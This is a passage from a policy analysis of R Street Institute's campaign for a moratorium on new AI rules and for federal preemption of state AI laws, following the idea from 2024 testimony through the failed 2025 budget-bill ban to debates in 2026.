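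The Taxpayers Protection Alliance had more success in July 2025, when Congress restored the full deduction for domestic research costs as part of a large tax and spending law. The same law gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare its scientific data for AI models. That work resembles one item on the senators' list, but the amount is less than half of one percent of the yearly sum they had requested.

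## R Street's proposed pause on new AI rules and its fate

Thierer's own plan for Congress left out research funding and dealt almost entirely with regulation, especially by the states. On May 17, 2024, two days after the roadmap came out, Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a broad AI law meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems. He signed it despite disliking that it covered discriminatory results "regardless of intent," and he asked Congress to preempt such state laws.

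In the R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, published three days later, Thierer endorsed Governor Polis's complaints and wrote that Congress had "done nothing" about the spread of state AI laws. One of those complaints, that the law regulates the results of AI, fits poorly with Thierer's own preference for regulating results. His argument about paperwork was better, because the law requires companies to assess the impact of some AI systems whether or not anyone has suffered discrimination.

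On May 29, Thierer proposed a "learning period" moratorium, in which Congress would block certain new federal and state AI rules for a time. He took the idea to Heinrich's Joint Economic Committee on June 4, where he made it the main part of what he called an "AI Opportunity Agenda" and attached the May article to his statement.

### What the moratorium would block

At the federal level, the moratorium would rule out a general AI regulator, new licensing schemes and open-ended liability. This half of the plan is weaker than it looks, because one Congress cannot bind the next, and a later one could create an AI regulator by passing an ordinary law. The moratorium would mainly restrain federal agencies.

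Preemption, the other half of the proposal, would have more force because states cannot repeal a federal law. Thierer wanted Congress to preempt "confusing" state and local rules that interfere with a national market in AI services. He exempted some areas that states have traditionally governed, including education, insurance and law enforcement, and admitted that drawing the line would be hard because AI affects almost every field. Colorado's law, for example, covers decisions about schooling and insurance as well as jobs, loans and housing, so Congress might have had to preempt part of it and leave the rest. If a national framework proved unworkable, Thierer wanted states to agree on similar light rules among themselves, perhaps through formal compacts.

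During the pause, each of the 439 federal departments would review its policies to identify which existing rules already deal with AI, which ones burden it too heavily, and how government services could use it. Thierer based this review partly on a 2020 memo from the Trump administration's budget office, which told agencies to avoid needlessly hampering AI. In his June testimony, he added that Congress could use the results to find gaps in the law and fill them with targeted remedies.

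This review would inform officials during the learning period, but Thierer set no deadline for it. He also did not say how long the moratorium should last or what finding would end it.

He also told the committee that experts had not agreed on a definition of AI, and gave this as a reason for Congress to be patient. The lack of an agreed definition is also a problem for the moratorium, because Congress would have to define AI to specify which state laws it was blocking.

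### The precedents

Thierer offered two earlier moratoriums as models. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and cities from taxing internet access or singling out online sales for extra taxes. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 limited federal safety rules for private human spaceflight, a pause that people in the space industry also call a learning period.

Both laws are much narrower than Thierer's proposal. The first concerns only taxes. The second restricts rules that protect the people on board, who must accept the risks in writing. A company still needs a federal license to launch, partly to protect people on the ground, and the regulator can act after a death or serious injury. His moratorium would forbid new licensing, and he did not name any kind of accident that would allow new rules before it ended.

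Neither pause ended on schedule. Congress banned taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. The spaceflight pause was originally due to end in 2012, but in May 2024 Congress extended it to 2028. A temporary pause on AI rules could also last far longer than its first supporters intended.

Thierer's other precedent, the Telecommunications Act of 1996, overrides state rules that keep companies out of the telephone market and directs the Federal Communications Commission to refrain from some regulation. He conceded that the commission mostly ignores that directive, which suggests that a moratorium might not restrain federal agencies very well either.

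### Comparison with the roadmap

The proposed moratorium and the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) address many of the same issues, though Thierer did not present the moratorium as a reply to the roadmap.

| Subject | The senators' roadmap | Thierer's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Apply it consistently to AI and look for gaps | Rely on it first and fill gaps with targeted remedies |
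| Review of federal rules | One report by the Comptroller General on laws and rules that affect AI innovation | A review by each of 439 departments |
| Skilled immigration | Consider legislation to improve the system for science and technology workers | Attract and keep the best data scientists and engineers |
| AI in government | Fund modern systems, including tools that find inefficient rules | Have agencies look for uses that improve services |
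| New federal rules | Consider rules based on capabilities, and when to require testing before release | No general regulator or new licensing during the pause |
| Liability | Consider whether AI needs new or clearer standards | No open-ended liability during the pause |
| State AI laws | No proposal to preempt them | Preempt those that interfere with a national market, with exceptions |

They agree most on the first four subjects, though they would carry out the review differently. A department knows its own rules better than the Comptroller General does, but it has a reason to conclude that it needs them, whereas he has no rules to defend. Congress would also find one report easier to use than 439.

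The senators left the choices about new federal rules and liability to the committees. Thierer's proposed pause would have removed some of those choices before the committees had studied them. He thought a pause would prevent rash decisions while lawmakers tested their predictions.

State law is the clearest difference. The senators mention states mainly as partners, for example when encouraging them to use federal tools for protecting elections. They support a national privacy law but don't say whether it should override state privacy laws.

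### The House takes up the idea

Thierer at first found little support for preemption in Congress. When he argued for it before the House AI task force in 2024, he got a "very icy reception," he told Frazier and colleagues. Obernolte agreed with him, and Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, was somewhat sympathetic, but few others were interested. Thierer had read nearly all of the more than 100 AI bills in that Congress and could not remember one that mentioned preemption.

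The task force published its 273-page report in December 2024. Thierer praised its sober tone and its advice to treat different uses of AI separately. But he said the members had recommended a study on state laws, which he called "chickening out." Lawfare lists federal preemption among the report's sections, so the members did address the subject, but they postponed the decision he wanted.

In the same interview, Frazier presented Thierer with the argument for letting states experiment so that Congress can later adopt what works. Thierer accepted that states may apply their existing laws to AI, but he objected to each state adding its own checks on algorithms before any harm occurs. He therefore wanted federal law to set a ceiling that states could not exceed. The usual alternative is a floor, a national minimum that states can add to.

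The idea advanced much further in the next Congress, which Republicans controlled. In April 2025, Thierer (2025) argued for it to a House working group on privacy in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. On May 14 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and on May 22 the full House passed it as part of a large budget bill. *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, a press report reposted by the R Street Institute, noted that Thierer had proposed a moratorium the year before, though that doesn't prove the committee took the idea from him.

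The House version differed from Thierer's outline in important ways. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained that it restricted only states and local governments, so Congress and federal agencies could still make new AI rules. It also had no general exceptions for education, insurance or law enforcement. A state could keep a requirement on AI if federal law also imposed it, or if the state applied it equally to other systems that did the same job. A state rule written only for insurers' AI systems might have survived under Thierer's outline, but the House bill would probably have blocked it.

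Supporters of the ban relied heavily on the number of state proposals. In *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), Frazier and Thierer counted almost eight new AI bills a day, most of them in the states. But legislatures reject most bills, and rejected bills impose no compliance costs on companies. Thierer himself had published *More States Reject Fear-Based AI Regulation* that March. A count of the laws in force and the conflicts between them would have been better evidence.

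### Preemption without protection

Critics mainly objected that Congress would be blocking state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Representative Jan Schakowsky, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee handling the issue, said the ban would leave consumers unprotected online.

In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, his May 2025 testimony to that subcommittee, Thierer replied that existing general laws would still apply and that states could also pass new rules as long as these were technology-neutral and did not interfere with interstate trade in AI. He and Frazier pointed out that Congress had preempted some state rules in the early years of the internet without writing replacements. Thierer also had support from Democratic governors who worried about a patchwork of state laws, including Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Polis. Polis endorsed the moratorium.

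The reply is right that the moratorium would not have made discrimination by an AI system legal. But some AI laws give people information that general laws don't. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* describes a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI tools for screening job applicants. Employers must also tell applicants about the tool and let them ask for another process. The moratorium would probably have stopped the city from enforcing this law, and applicants would again have had trouble detecting a discriminatory rating.

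Writing neutral rules might also have been harder than Frazier and Thierer suggested. They advised a state worried about biased lending to strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision systems. But the House bill defined such systems broadly enough to include ordinary statistical scoring, so a law covering all of them could still have violated the ban. To be safe, the state might have had to apply the same requirement to human loan officers.

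According to the R Street Institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*, Thierer hoped Congress would follow the moratorium with a national framework. The framework might give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute that the senators had wanted to fund. But blocking state laws first would give AI companies less reason to support federal rules, and Congress had so far passed very few.

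### Defeat in the Senate

The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but the chamber's rules barred provisions unrelated to the budget. Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Thierer said in the R Street Institute's *Senate one step closer to passing 10-year halt on state AI regulation* that this would make the ban easier to defend under those rules, though he would have preferred outright preemption.

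The provision needed only a simple majority, but it failed to win one in a Senate that Republicans controlled. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions for children's safety and for people's voices and likenesses. She then withdrew her support, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin somewhat exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he knew he had lost.

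President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order against state AI laws, singling out Colorado's for criticism and threatening to withhold federal money. According to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025), Colorado went ahead anyway, though it had already delayed the law's start to June 30, 2026. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so R Street still needed Congress to act.

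### The 2026 debate

In June 2026 the press reported a possible bargain in which technology companies would support a package of online safety bills and, in return, the White House would back some preemption of state AI laws. Thierer and his colleague Josh Withrow opposed it in the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills is a Bad Deal* (2026).

Withrow and Thierer objected most to the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms a legal duty to protect minors from harms such as anxiety and depression. In their view, this would let the Federal Trade Commission decide what speech was harmful. A second bill would make app stores check every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. They wrote that courts had found such requirements unconstitutional. The law is less settled than they suggested, because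 in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. But that ruling does not decide whether a state or Congress can require checks for every app.

They also expected to get little in return. They warned of "Swiss cheese" preemption, in which existing state AI laws would survive, states could add many more, and companies would also have to meet new federal minimums. This was partly a guess, because the details of the deal were not public.

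R Street had asked for preemption for two years, but its refusal shows that it would not accept new limits on speech in exchange. This fits its general views but makes preemption harder to pass. The dispute over Blackburn's exceptions had already shown that some Republicans cared more about protecting children and artists than about a uniform national market. The roadmap had also called for committees to consider legislation on both subjects.

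By September R Street was opposing a much more restrictive proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a cabinet department for AI. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. In R Street's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman called the bill's provisions some of the most radical in American legislative history.

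Thierer and Thielman saw a contradiction between this bill and Sanders's earlier plans to pay for public programs from AI companies' profits, since a pause would shrink those profits. The two plans are in tension, but a person could reasonably want to tax today's AI while stopping development of something far more dangerous. They also cited a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure spending between 2025 and 2032, which gives some idea of what a long pause might cost but doesn't address Sanders's concern about the danger.

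Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI*, Thierer (2026) predicted that they would spend more time investigating the administration than working with it and would be unlikely to pass a comprehensive AI law. He expected the states to keep regulating chatbots, deepfakes and pricing algorithms, and then to start regulating robots. He thought much of the burden of these rules would fall on small companies that build AI applications, and he was no longer confident about the future of open-source AI.
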